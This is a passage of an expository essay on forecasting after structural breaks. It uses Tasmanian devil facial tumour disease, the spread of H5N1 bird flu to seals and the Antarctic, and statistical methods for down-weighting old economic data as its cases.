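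Photographs taken in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996 are the first record of the disease. McCallum and Jones (2006), in *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, report that six biologists trapped more than 2,000 devils between 1964 and 1995 without seeing a case. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.15% of devils had visible tumours over that period as a whole. That estimate was probably correct, but it was no guide to what would happen once the cancer began to spread.

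The cancer has no reservoir in another species, which gave biologists some reason to hope that it would die out before the devils did. But it spreads through bites, and devils bite each other most when they mate, so there may be no population density below which the disease would die out.

*Transmission dynamics of Tasmanian devil facial tumor disease may lead to disease-induced extinction* (McCallum, Jones and colleagues, 2009) supported this concern with data from devils tagged and recaptured at six sites. At one site, the population had fallen by up to 90% over 12 years, yet more than half of the two- to three-year-olds still had the disease. The data fit a model in which transmission depended on the infected share of the population, but not one in which it fell in proportion to the density of infected devils.

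### The extinction forecasts

The most detailed local forecast covered the Freycinet Peninsula in eastern Tasmania, where the disease appeared in 2001. *Distribution and Impacts of Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumor Disease* (McCallum, Tompkins and colleagues, 2007) reported that the number of adults there was roughly halving every year. Fewer than 50 devils remained, fewer than ten of them aged two or over. Both the trend and a simulation pointed to local extinction 10 to 15 years after the disease arrived.

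The simulation's result depended heavily on the latent period, the time between catching the cancer and being able to pass it on. The population died out with a latent period of 12 months, but with 6 months it stabilised at about 15% of the number the habitat could support, with 7% of the devils diseased at any time. The researchers had used 12 months because one captive devil had developed tumours after ten months, but newer evidence from captivity favoured 6 months, and therefore survival at low numbers.

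A conference abstract by McCallum and Jones (2007), *Managing a fatal infectious cancer in a threatened species*, forecast "likely extinction in 15-20 years" for the species as a whole, or between 2022 and 2027. The 2009 paper cited an extrapolation of 25 to 30 years, which extends to the late 2030s.

The local forecasts have failed. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that devils still live throughout their range, including where the disease has been present longest. In *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations*, Cunningham, Comte and colleagues (2021) estimate that the wild population fell from 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020. They expected the decline to level off within a decade, and found that the disease spread quickly where devils were common and more slowly where they were scarce.

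This last finding suggests that density matters, at least for how fast the disease moves across the island. But *Disruption of Metapopulation Structure Reduces Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumour Disease Spread at the Expense of Abundance and Genetic Diversity* (2021) describes a density-based model in which the disease becomes less common soon after devil numbers start to fall. Field biologists have found that it stays common. Transmission probably depends partly on density and partly on the share of devils infected. The 2009 researchers were right that scarcity alone would not stop the cancer, but this did not make extinction inevitable.

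### The dispute over slower spread

Some of the evidence that the epidemic has slowed comes from the tumours' genes. In *A transmissible cancer shifts from emergence to endemism in Tasmanian devils*, Patton, Lawrance and colleagues (2020) sequenced 51 tumours collected between 2003 and 2018 and used their mutations to build a dated family tree. From the rate at which the tree branched, they estimated the effective reproduction number, which is the average number of devils each infected devil infects. It had peaked at about 3.5 and then fallen to about 1. At 1, the number of infections holds steady and the disease becomes endemic, or permanently present.

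Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison rejected the 2020 paper's analysis in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* (2024). They calculated that the sequencing had read each stretch of tumour DNA only about nine times, when studies of this kind usually need at least 30. The 2020 paper's mutation rate was about 1,300 times their own estimate, and closer to a virus's rate than a mammalian cancer's. They concluded that most of the supposed mutations were errors, which would make the family tree meaningless.

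They also objected that both teams had chosen tumours to cover as many places, dates and genetic types as possible. Such a sample contains too few closely related tumours, which distorts any estimate of how fast the disease was spreading, and better sequencing could not fix this.

Patton's group replied in a *Response to "No evidence that transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism"* (2025). They conceded that they had filtered their data poorly, and said that a stricter analysis gave a mutation rate close to their critics' figure. They still found that the reproduction number had fallen to about 1, both in their own data and in their critics'. This largely answers the complaint about errors, but does less to answer the one about sampling, because the critics had said their own collection had the same bias.

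The case that devils will persist does not depend on this dispute. Stammnitz and colleagues accept that the decline has slowed and that recent models predict the devils will survive at low density, although they call the outlook "uncertain".

### Why the declines slowed

A population's decline can slow even if no individual animal changes. Suppose a disease reaches 1,000 animals, of which 900 are highly vulnerable and die at a rate of 80% a year. The other 100 die at a rate of 10% a year, because they are hardier or live where the disease rarely reaches them. Ignoring births, 270 animals remain after one year, a loss of 73%. By the fifth year the yearly loss has fallen to 12%, because almost all the survivors belong to the less vulnerable group. At the end of that year 59 animals are left, whereas a forecaster who assumed a 73% loss every year would have expected about one.

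The early rate mostly reflects the animals that die first. If what sets the survivors apart is inherited, they also pass it on, and the population evolves. Projecting the early rate forward would be correct if all the animals were equally vulnerable and equally exposed, so a forecaster needs to ask how much they vary.

Devils do vary, despite their low genetic diversity. Storfer and colleagues report signs of recent selection at 186 places in the genome, and a growing number of wild devils whose tumours have shrunk without treatment. In one analysis, the devil's genes explained 12% of the variation in how quickly devils became infected, the tumour's genes explained 8%, and the two in combination explained 32%. The tumour is therefore evolving too, and some of the slowdown may come from changes in the cancer.

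*Boost or Bust* (2025) discusses an immune gene that some devils lack. Selection may be favouring its loss where the disease has been present for a long time. Devils without the gene are more likely to make antibodies against the tumour, but they do not necessarily survive it.

Behaviour and breeding matter as well. Devils with large tumours have less contact with others. After a population falls, females use smaller areas that overlap less, so they have fewer chances to meet and bite each other. The cancer also develops slowly enough that an infected female can often breed once more before she dies, and mothers do not pass it to their young before birth.

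By 2006, McCallum and Jones had noticed three times as many female devils breeding in their first year. This compensates for some of the deaths, but *The complex effects of modern oncogenic environments on the fitness, evolution and conservation of wildlife species* (2024) points out that the seasons prevent devils from breeding any earlier than that.

A straight projection leaves out all of these responses. Some could not have shown up in the first few years of data, because selection takes generations and females spread out only after numbers have fallen. But the forecasters already knew about the earlier breeding and the uncertain latent period, and could have given more weight to survival at low numbers.

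### Survival at a fraction of former numbers

Devils could still go extinct. Storfer and colleagues' review compares two simulations that run for 50 devil generations, or about a century, and devils died out in more than a fifth of runs in both. In the first, by Wells and colleagues (2019), the cancer died out in 57% of runs, devils and cancer coexisted in 22%, and devils died out in 21%. In the second, by Clement and colleagues (2024), which allows both devils and cancer to evolve, devils survived in 77% of runs. The review presents this as an improvement on 57%, but devils survived in 79% of runs in the first simulation, including the runs with coexistence.

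Even if devils survive, the disease has reduced their population by more than two-thirds and their density in affected areas by 82%. Storfer and colleagues think a return to former numbers is unlikely. Feral cats have increased where devils have declined, and southern brown bandicoots, which the cats hunt, have become scarcer. For the little brown bat, even the curve that levels off leaves fewer than 1% of an infected colony alive.

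The biologists who predicted local extinction came much closer to the actual number of devils than someone who expected devils to carry on as before. That person would score better if the only question were whether the species died out. The biologists were right that the process had changed and that losses would be enormous, but they wrongly assumed that the early rate of loss would last.

### A second fungus and a second cancer

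The slower rate may not last either, because each population has so far adapted to only one new disease. Fischer and colleagues found that two closely related fungi cause white-nose syndrome in Europe and Asia. The one that reached America lives mainly on large mouse-eared bats. The other, which has not reached America, lives mainly on other bats, especially Daubenton's bat. The two fungi often share a cave but show no sign of exchanging genes.

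If the second fungus reached North America, it could harm bats that the first had spared, as well as species that are now recovering. A single introduced clone of the first fungus caused the losses since 2006, so a species that was unharmed by it may still be vulnerable to the second.

Devils already face a second transmissible cancer, which arose independently in a male devil and became known in 2016. Most cases so far are on one peninsula in south-eastern Tasmania, but the disease is gradually spreading north. In laboratory cultures, its cells grow twice as fast as those of the first cancer and outcompete them when the two are grown together, even when they start as 30% of the mix. Researchers are still studying whether the same happens in wild devils. Both simulations of the devils' future include only the first cancer.

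## Bird flu's spread to seals and the Antarctic

Biologists identified the amphibian fungus about two decades after frogs began to decline. Bird flu is a better test of whether people can recognise a change before it causes harm, because scientists published warnings about the Antarctic before the disease reached it. At the time, it was the only major region with no recorded case of highly pathogenic bird flu, which can kill most of the birds it infects.

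### From poultry to wild birds

Wild ducks, gulls and shorebirds have long carried mild strains of bird flu that rarely make them ill. The deadly strains arise in poultry, and governments eliminated most of them by clearing the infection from farms. But one lineage, which includes the H5N1 virus, emerged in Asia in 1996 and became permanently established in Asian and African poultry.

Dewar, Vanstreels and colleagues report in *Biological Risk Assessment of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in the Southern Ocean* that the lineage caused notable outbreaks in wild birds in 2005 and 2014, but there was little evidence that wild birds could sustain it without new infections from poultry. That changed in 2016, and a new form of H5N1 then spread through wild birds across Europe, reaching North America in late 2021 and South America in late 2022. It travelled from Colombia to the southern tip of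 Chile, more than 6,000 km, in under six months.

Part of the explanation is genetic. When two flu viruses infect the same animal, they can exchange segments of their genomes, and *Seabirds' mortalities in Antarctica caused by HPAIV* credits an exchange in 2020 with widening the range of places and species the virus could reach. Genome sequences make it close to certain that the exchange happened, but its role in the spread is an inference. Banyard, Bennison and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and spread of high pathogenicity avian influenza virus H5N1*, say only that such exchanges and adaptation to wild birds "likely underpin" the virus's broad impact.

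Experiments give firmer evidence that the relationship between the virus and its hosts has changed. Dewar and colleagues cite a study in which the virus replicated better in waterfowl, and another that found it in the guts of wild ducks and geese, from which it could spread through droppings as the mild strains do. In a third study, 58% of infected mallards showed no signs of illness, and such birds can carry an infection a long way.

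The migration routes were old, unlike the trade in live frogs. The risk of spread along them rose because the virus could now survive in birds that made the journey. A forecaster who watched only for new routes would have missed this increase.

### The toll among seals and sea lions

Some published death tolls are carcass counts, while others are estimates for a whole population or the number of animals missing from a later survey.

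| Animals | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sea lions in Peru, to August 2023 | 9,314 dead | Reported deaths |
| Sea lions and some fur seals in Chile, 2023 | 16,856 dead | Reported deaths, few of them tested |
| Elephant seal pups at Punta Delgada, Argentina, 10 October 2023 | 570 dead | Carcasses counted at one colony |
| Elephant seal pups across Península Valdés, Argentina, 2023 | About 17,500 dead | Estimate |
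| Breeding female elephant seals at Península Valdés, 2024 | About 4,700 fewer than in 2022 | Missing from the most crowded areas |
| Breeding female elephant seals on South Georgia, 2024 | About 4,000 fewer than in 2022 | Missing from three beaches |
| The same, for the whole island | About 53,000 fewer | Scaled up from the three beaches |

The sea lion figures come from Dewar and colleagues. *Epidemiological data of an influenza A/H5N1 outbreak in elephant seals in Argentina* (Uhart, Vanstreels and colleagues, 2024) gives a later total of more than 30,000 for the two countries. Nobody tested most of the carcasses, so some of the animals may have died of other causes, but the counts also omit animals that died at sea.

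Punta Delgada, a breeding colony on Península Valdés, provides the best direct evidence, because biologists had counted the seals there in the same week of earlier years. In 2013, 2015 and 2022, about 1% of the pups were dead by early October. In 2023, 71% were dead by then, and 95% by mid-November. Uhart and colleagues also found at least 35 dead adults and subadults, whereas even one had been rare before. Samples from four pups and one subadult male all tested positive for bird flu.

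Mongabay's *Argentina's elephant seals face 100-year recovery after avian flu devastation* (2025) reports 17,500 pup deaths for the whole peninsula, a less direct figure. A 97% death rate would give about that number if each of the peninsula's 18,000 breeding females had one pup.

The number of adults that died is unknown, and it matters more for the population's future than the number of pups that died. Campagna, Condit and colleagues (2025) modelled five scenarios in *Predicting Population Consequences of an Epidemic of High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza*. Losing nearly all the pups had the smallest effect, because many pups die young in any year, and it would not reduce breeding numbers until 2027. If many adult females had died too, the population would need decades to recover. Noticias Ambientales' *Avian flu elephant seals would take 100 years to heal* reports that the number of females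 in the most crowded areas fell from 6,938 in 2022 to 2,256 in 2024, a drop that fits the scenarios with many adult deaths.

South Georgia, a British island in the Southern Ocean, has the world's largest population of southern elephant seals. *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Viruses (HPAIV) Associated with Major Southern Elephant Seal Decline* (Bamford, Fenney and colleagues, 2025) compares drone photographs of the island's three largest breeding beaches, taken on nearly the same dates in 2022 and 2024. The number of females fell by 35%, 44% and 62%, an average of 47%. Numbers normally vary by less than 10% from year to year.

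The island-wide figure of 53,000 comes from applying that 47% to a 1995 census. But the 47% is an average that gives each beach equal weight, and the largest beach had the smallest fall. Adding the three counts gives a fall of 41%, which would mean about 46,000 missing females. The three beaches held less than a sixth of the island's seals in 1995, and smaller or more isolated beaches may have had smaller falls.

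Some of the missing seals may still be alive. Bamford and colleagues suggest that some females lost their pups in 2023, left before mating, and so did not come ashore to give birth in 2024. Others may have moved to different beaches. The researchers think these explanations can't explain the whole fall, and that many of the missing seals probably died. Further surveys can test this, because females that only skipped a season should return.

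### How the virus spread between seals

In earlier outbreaks, mammals appeared to catch the virus from birds and rarely pass it on. After seals died in New England in 2022, investigators concluded that birds had probably infected them. In South America, Uhart and colleagues found that a single transmission from a bird to a marine mammal, probably in Peru or Chile, had given rise to a group of related viruses in five countries. Of the 40 viruses they analyzed in this group, 33 came from marine mammals, and the viruses shared mutations associated with adaptation to mammals.

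The order of deaths also suggests that the virus spread between mammals. In Argentina, sea lions began dying in mid-August and elephant seals in late September, but terns died in large numbers only in November. If birds had been the main source, their deaths should have come earlier. The evidence for transmission between mammals is therefore strong, although nobody observed it directly. Such transmission means that the process generating the risk changed again after the virus reached South America, when seals and sea lions began to spread it themselves.

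### Warnings before the virus reached the Antarctic

In August 2022, before the virus had reached South America, the Antarctic Wildlife Health Working Group of the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR) advised people working in the Antarctic to act as if it would arrive in the coming summer. The group's report, *The Risk of Avian Influenza in the Southern Ocean*, rated the risk as high for the three summers from 2022/23 to 2024/25. The group reasoned that skuas, gulls and terns would bring the virus from infected regions between September and November, just as other birds gathered to breed.

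Little in the past record suggested this would happen. By early 2023, the lineage had existed for 27 southern summers without a recorded outbreak in the region. If the chance of an outbreak had been the same each summer, the exact version of the rule of three would put it below about 11%. But only one of those summers came after the virus had reached South America. If the earlier summers no longer count, the same method rules out only chances above 95%.

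Around September 2023, Dewar and colleagues published their more detailed assessment. They rated arrival from South America by bird as highly likely, and arrival by seal as moderately likely. To compare places, they scored each from 1 to 5 on closeness to other land, presence of reservoir hosts and human activity. They multiplied the three scores and rescaled the result:

vulnerability = 100 × (A × B × C − 1) / 124.

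South Georgia scored 3, 4 and 4, giving 37.9. The assessment of immediate risk also included distance to current outbreaks. The scores are rankings, not probabilities.

| Place | Vulnerability | Immediate risk | First reported detection or deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falkland Islands | 100 | 80 | 30 October 2023 |
| South Georgia | 37.9 | 22.7 | 8 October 2023 |
| Crozet Islands | 21.0 | 8.4 | October 2024 |
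| Kerguelen Islands | 8.9 | 1.8 | 2024 |

The main prediction came true within weeks. Researchers on Bird Island, off South Georgia, saw a sick giant petrel on 17 September and took samples from dying brown skuas on 8 October. The samples tested positive. Banyard and colleagues compared the virus's genes with those of other viruses and found that it had probably come from Argentina in a single introduction, separate from the one to the Falklands. Skuas had received the maximum score of 100 among the wildlife groups, but dying first does not prove that they brought the virus.

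By September 2023 the virus was already in Tierra del Fuego, so predicting its arrival in the Antarctic was fairly easy. The group's 2022 warning is more impressive, because the nearest outbreaks were then much further away. It was also less precise. Surveys had found no sign of the virus by March 2023, so a forecast of an outbreak in the first summer after the warning would have been wrong.

The assessment was less accurate about which animals and places would suffer most. Elephant seals scored 37.9, below penguins at 47.6 and far below fur seals and sea lions at 79.8. The scientists scored each wildlife group for susceptibility, behaviour and movement, then combined the scores using the same formula. They gave elephant seals 3 out of 5 for susceptibility because no one had confirmed a case in them. Two had died in Chile during the outbreak there, but nobody had tested them. Their overall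 score would have been 63.7 if they had received a 5 for susceptibility, as other true seals did. The scientists had disregarded the region's lack of recorded cases, but the lack of confirmed cases in elephant seals still lowered their estimate for a species that went on to suffer some of the heaviest losses.

The Falklands had the highest score, but early losses there were limited. Of the 13 carcasses tested by 10 December 2023, 4 were positive. *Pinnipeds and avian influenza* reports that more than 200 gentoo penguin chicks were dead or dying by late January. The Crozet Islands had a much lower score, yet *Circumpolar spread of avian influenza H5N1 to southern Indian Ocean islands* describes a beach on one island where only 8 of the more than 270 pups counted a few weeks earlier were still alive. Rating the immediate risk as low was reasonable for the summer of 2023/24, but the risk stayed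 low only until the virus had established itself on South Georgia, from which it spread east.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand were still free of the virus in September 2023, and both governments prepared for its arrival. Australia committed 113 million Australian dollars. New Zealand drew up plans with its poultry industry and began vaccinating 300 breeding birds from five of its most endangered species, including the kakapo, a flightless parrot.

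Australia confirmed its first mainland case of H5N1 on 20 June 2026, in a brown skua from a national park in Western Australia (Xinhua, *Australian gov't confirms first mainland case of H5N1 bird flu strain*, 2026). A sick giant petrel turned up nearby. Both are seabirds of the Southern Ocean, so the virus probably came from the south rather than Asia. If so, its arrival in the sub-Antarctic opened a new route to Australia.

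New Zealand confirmed its first case on 15 July, also in a brown skua. The New Zealand Government's *H5 bird flu confirmed in New Zealand* (2026) noted that Australia had so far found only single infected birds, with no mass deaths, and added, "We may see a similar pattern here." Less than three weeks later, Australia announced its first mass death of native seabirds, in South Australia (The Straits Times, *Australia confirms first mass mortality event from H5 bird flu*, 2026). Again, a few weeks of data from after the break were a poor guide to what followed.

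By 24 August, Australia had confirmed the virus in a dead seal and suspected it in a fur seal (Scimex, *EXPERT REACTION*, 2026). New Zealand had found a second case in July, in a native hawk, and its chief veterinary officer expected the virus to become permanently established within months (Xinhua, *New Zealand confirms 2nd case of H5 bird flu in native bird*, 2026). An expert later confirmed that the case discovered second had come first (Otago Daily Times, *Second discovered bird flu case came first, expert confirms*), so there was a small detection lag even though officials were looking for the virus.

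### Outbreaks that came late or not at all

Forecasts based on migration routes and host species were better for the Antarctic than forecasts based on the region's lack of recorded cases. The same reasoning could have produced many false alarms elsewhere. Shorebirds, which can carry bird flu, migrate from Asia to Australia every year, and the lineage had been in Asian poultry since 1996, but mainland Australia had no confirmed case of this H5N1 strain until 2026. Anyone predicting its arrival each year would have been wrong far more often than right, even though the danger was real.

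Related H5 viruses had killed thousands of seabirds in southern Africa since 2017, and many seabirds range widely over the Southern Ocean. Dewar and colleagues nevertheless rated arrival from Africa as unlikely because the virus had "never made the jump". This base-rate argument is weak, because six summers without an arrival rule out only a yearly chance above about 39%. They still seem to have been right about the route, since Bamford and colleagues report that the virus reached the Crozet and Kerguelen islands from South Georgia.

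A known route and a susceptible host show that an outbreak is possible, but not how likely it is in a given year. As with the chytrid fungus, estimating that likelihood would require also counting the occasions when no outbreak occurred. The count should include warnings that attracted less attention than the Antarctic one. In 2024, for example, *Endangered Galápagos sea lions and fur seals* argued that the virus could be "catastrophic" for the islands' seals because they gather in dense colonies and had no immunity to it.

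## Economic forecasting: how much old data to keep after a break

Once bird flu had reached South America, the earlier summers without an Antarctic outbreak were almost worthless as evidence. Breaks in economic series are usually less complete. Growth or inflation settles at a new level, but the old figures remain a rough guide to it. Economists can also test rules for giving old data less weight on hundreds of long series.

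In May 2023 the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, why a bank more than 300 years old looked only at the last 30 years when it assessed the risks to inflation. Pill answered that policy had been different in those years because the Bank was targeting inflation. Pesaran and Smith (2024) describe the exchange in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* and note that the 30 years up to 2019 had no large shocks comparable to the pandemic or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022 the Bank had forecast inflation of 5.5% for early 2023, but the actual figure was 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors, and a longer record might not have helped. Still, there were reasons both for and against using the older data, which came from a different policy regime but contained most of the examples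 of large shocks.

### Bias against noise

Suppose a quantity such as yearly growth varies randomly around a mean, with variance s². At a known date, the mean shifts by d. A forecaster wants to estimate the current mean from n1 observations made before the shift and n2 made after it.

The average of the old observations is off by d. This is its bias, and collecting more old data does not reduce it. The average of the new observations has no bias, but if there are only a few of them it is noisy, with variance s²/n2. Suppose the forecaster gives the old average a weight of w and the new one a weight of 1 − w. The expected squared error is then

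w²d² + w²s²/n1 + (1 − w)²s²/n2.

The first term is the squared bias and the other two are noise. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when w(d² + s²/n1) = (1 − w)s²/n2. The best weight on the old average is therefore

w = (s²/n2) / (d² + s²/n1 + s²/n2).

The old average should get more weight when the new one is noisy, and less when the shift is large. The table shows the results for s = 1, with 100 old observations and 4 new ones. "Pooled" means the forecaster ignores the break and counts all 104 observations equally.

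| Shift d | Best weight on old average | Squared error, best weight | Squared error, new data only | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 3.71 |

Pooling gives the old average a weight of n1/(n1 + n2). Putting that weight into the error formula shows that pooling beats using the new data alone whenever

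d² < s²(1/n1 + 1/n2).

In this case, the full record gives a better forecast than the four new observations alone if the mean has shifted by less than about 0.51 standard deviations. A forecaster who knows that the mean has moved by half a standard deviation should therefore still prefer the full record, though only by a small margin. A weighted average of the two estimates would be much better than either.

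Dropping the old data never pushes the expected squared error above 0.25, while the error from pooling grows without limit as the shift gets larger. Dropping the old data is therefore safer if a forecaster has at least a few new observations and suspects a large break.

A longer old record makes little difference. With d = 0.5, raising n1 from 100 to 10,000 moves the best weight on the old average only from 0.49 to 0.50, because the extra data don't reduce the bias. Each old observation counts for less as the old record grows. Its weight relative to a new observation is 1/(1 + n1d²/s²), which with n1 = 100 is 1/26 for a shift of 0.5 and 1/401 for a shift of 2. The power prior, a Bayesian method, also counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one.

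Forecasts of American inflation seem to have suffered from this kind of bias. Rossi shows that both the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and then too much for two decades after 1980. Giving too much weight to earlier years would produce this pattern, although unpredictable oil prices also contributed to the errors of the 1970s.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know d and has to estimate it from the same few new observations. In the example, the standard error of the difference between the two averages (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.51. If the true shift is 0.5, the observed difference will usually fall between −0.5 and 1.5. The correct weight on the old average is then 0.49, but a forecaster who observed a difference of 0 would give it a weight of 0.96, and one who observed 1.5 would give it 0.10.

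### Breaks that are real but too small to act on

The oldest standard test for a break is the Chow test of 1960. The forecaster chooses a possible break date in advance, then fits one model to the whole record and separate models to the data before and after that date. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

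Forecasters who choose a break date after looking at the data will find breaks too easily. In 1993 Donald Andrews published a test that checks every date except those near the ends of the record, then compares the largest result with a stricter threshold than it would use for a date chosen in advance. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method allows for several breaks. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that leave the smallest errors, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would.

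These tests check whether the process has changed. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error loss*, instead test whether dropping the pre-break data would make the forecast more accurate. If the date of the break is known, their test requires the shift to exceed the limit derived above, which is one standard error of the difference between the two averages.

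If the date of the break is unknown, the threshold is higher, at about three standard errors for a break 15% of the way through the record and about 1.2 for one 85% of the way through. It is higher because the forecaster may get the date wrong, discarding good new observations if the date is too late or including old ones if it is too early. Early breaks have the highest threshold partly because the search leaves out the ends of the record, so the estimated date tends to be too late. A shift of two standard errors early in the record may therefore be real, and a test may even detect it, but the full record will still give the better forecast.

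Boot and Pick applied both kinds of test to 130 monthly American series, using ten years of data at a time. In a model that predicted each month from the one before, the standard test found a break in 21.9% of the ten-year samples, and their own test found one worth acting on in 10.2%. In a model that used the previous six months, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. Acting only on the breaks that passed their test reduced the average squared error by about 5% in the first model and 7% in the second, compared with acting on every break the standard test found. These averages leave out samples in which no test found a break.

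This helps explain why, in 1996, James Stock and Mark Watson found breaks in many American series but little benefit from modelling them. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, present their result as theoretical support for that finding. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, a short summary of the research, says forecasters should probably worry about breaks less than they do.

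That advice suits series in which most shifts are small compared with the noise. It would have been bad advice for forecasting earthquakes in Oklahoma, where rates in some places rose about a hundredfold. Even in the American data, some labour-market and consumption series had breaks worth acting on in up to 70% of samples, while prices and the stock market had hardly any. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, Boot and Pick's test found about as many breaks as the standard test.

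### Choosing how far back to look

The simplest remedy is to use only the most recent observations, called a window. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that the best window can start before the break. In the example with four new observations and a shift of 0.5, the best window contains eight observations, four from each side of the break. Its expected squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the new data alone and 0.13 for the best weights. The window does worse than the best weights because it counts four old observations in full and ignores the other 96.

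To find the best window this way, the forecaster must know the size and date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann also suggested holding back the latest observations and choosing the window that would have predicted them best, or averaging the forecasts from many windows. Holding data back is hard when there are only four new observations.

Accuracy also depends on how a method weights the data inside its window. *SynForecast* (2026) describes an experiment on 300 artificial monthly series, each paired with a copy that was identical until its level suddenly shifted by three times the typical standard deviation. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older breaks but did badly when the break fell inside its window. A smoothing method coped far better with a break six months back, even though it was fitted to the whole record.

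Two recent papers describe methods that choose the window automatically. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) begins with a trial window, uses it to estimate the model's current coefficients while allowing for drift, and then searches for the best window. The forecaster still has to choose the trial window.

Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, compare each window with all the shorter ones. They reject a long window if its estimate fits the recent data much worse than a shorter window's own estimate does. They set the threshold for "much worse" by resampling the shorter window many times to see how much its estimate varies by chance. They use the longest window that passes. Suppose there are 250 days of data before a break and 250 after it, and the old and new levels differ by d. The average over all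 500 days lies halfway between the two levels, so its squared distance from the recent average is about d²/4. If that exceeds the threshold, the method drops the older 250 days.

Li and colleagues used daily losses in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2005 to 2025 to test how well the method forecast the size of losses on the worst days. Over the whole period, their method had the lowest average error score, 2.26, compared with 2.36 for a fixed window of 250 days and 2.44 for the full record. But it was not the best in any of the three crises they examined, so the best method on average may not be the best when the process is changing. An earlier adaptive method did better in the 2008 crisis and in the pandemic, and a fixed window of 750 days did slightly better when the United States raised tariffs in 2025.

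### Weighting and combining

A forecaster can also keep the whole record and give the older part less weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the best weight for each observation. For a single shift in the mean, the result is equivalent to the formula for w above, which gives every old observation the same weight and every new observation a higher one. Forecasters often use weights that decline smoothly with age. These suit a process that drifts but fit a sudden break poorly.

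With more than one past break, it may not be best to give the most recent data the highest weight. Suppose the mean was 2, then 0, and is now 1. The two earlier periods are biased in opposite directions, so their average equals the current mean.

Pesaran and colleagues find that getting the date of a break wrong generally does more harm than getting its size wrong. They therefore also derive weights that average over all possible dates. When they forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, methods that first estimated a break date did poorly, and the averaged weights gave the largest improvement over equal weights.

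*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) extends this trade-off to machine learning, including neural networks. Brock and Nagler split the avoidable error of a prediction into a learning error, which comes from having too little data, and a drift error, which comes from using data that no longer apply. The learning error depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with a shift of 0.5, the best weights give the 4 new and 100 old observations an effective sample size of about 15. With a shift of 2, it is between 4 and 5. Brock and Nagler also point out that prediction is "hopeless" without some assumption that connects the future to the past, because the next observation could come from an unrelated process.

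A forecaster can use any of these weights only after noticing the break. Andrews's test and others like it usually exclude the last 5% to 15% of the record, so in a century of yearly data they cannot find a break in the most recent 5 to 15 years. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010) studies the alternative of testing again with each new observation. This requires a stricter threshold than a single test does, because a forecaster who keeps testing at the usual threshold will eventually get a false alarm.

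After an alarm, their forecaster waits until there are enough new data to fit a second model, then moves gradually from the old model to the new one. In a ten-step changeover, for example, the new model's weight rises from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The schedule is the same whether the break is large or small. In the earlier example, a shift of 2 would justify a weight of 94% on the new data after four observations, but this schedule would give them 40% even with no waiting period.

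Eklund and colleagues tried this on about 200 British and American series. Compared with using the full record, monitoring did little harm but also brought little benefit. They recommend averaging forecasts from many windows by default, because it often helped and rarely made forecasts much worse.

A forecasting method can also perform well on average but poorly after a break. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) examines a correction to the average of several forecasts. The correction relies on persistence, the tendency of one period's deviation to carry over into the next. In one set of simulations, persistence fell sharply halfway through. The correction reduced squared error by 27% over the whole period but increased it by 11% after the break, with the largest increase in the first 12 periods. A forecaster who chose the method for its overall success would have relied on a base rate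 that no longer held.

### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

Another break may come before the event the forecaster wants to predict. Maheu and Gordon (2007), in *Learning, Forecasting and Structural Breaks*, allow for this by running many versions of the same model. Each version assumes that the latest break came at a different date and uses only the data since then. Versions that predict well get more weight. One more version assumes that a break will occur before the next observation, so it has no data and relies entirely on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

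If λ is the probability of a break before the next observation, then

forecast = (1 − λ) × (weighted average of the existing versions) + λ × (forecast from prior beliefs).

This is a mixture forecast, an average weighted by the probability that each process holds. The forecaster can set λ by judgement and raise it when news or a new theory suggests a break is coming. After a break the forecast becomes much less certain, then more certain again as new data arrive.

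The second term depends on what the forecaster thinks a new regime would look like. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, describe two common assumptions. One is that new regimes resemble the average of all past regimes, so the next decade is as likely to look like the 1950s as the 2000s. The other is that a new regime starts from the latest one and moves a random distance away. Both treat past breaks as a guide to the size of future ones. If the forecaster instead assumes no link between past and new regimes and has only vague prior beliefs, the forecast after a break can be extreme and unreasonable.

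Bauwens and colleagues compared formal models of the break process with simpler methods on 60 American series, 39 quarterly and 21 monthly, covering 1959 to 2011. They found breaks in most of the series. The formal models forecast best for some series, and simple rolling windows did for others.

The ranking also depended on the measure of success. Models with breaks generally did better when scored only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, but models without breaks often did better when scored on the probability they had assigned to the outcome. The second measure is more relevant to rare disasters, where the forecaster needs the probability of an extreme outcome more than a good central estimate.

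Their finding that breaks matter for forecasting in most series seems to conflict with Boot and Pick's, but the two studies covered different spans. A record of up to 50 years is more likely to contain large breaks than a ten-year sample, so a forecaster with a long record has more reason to worry about them.

### When people respond to policy and forecasts

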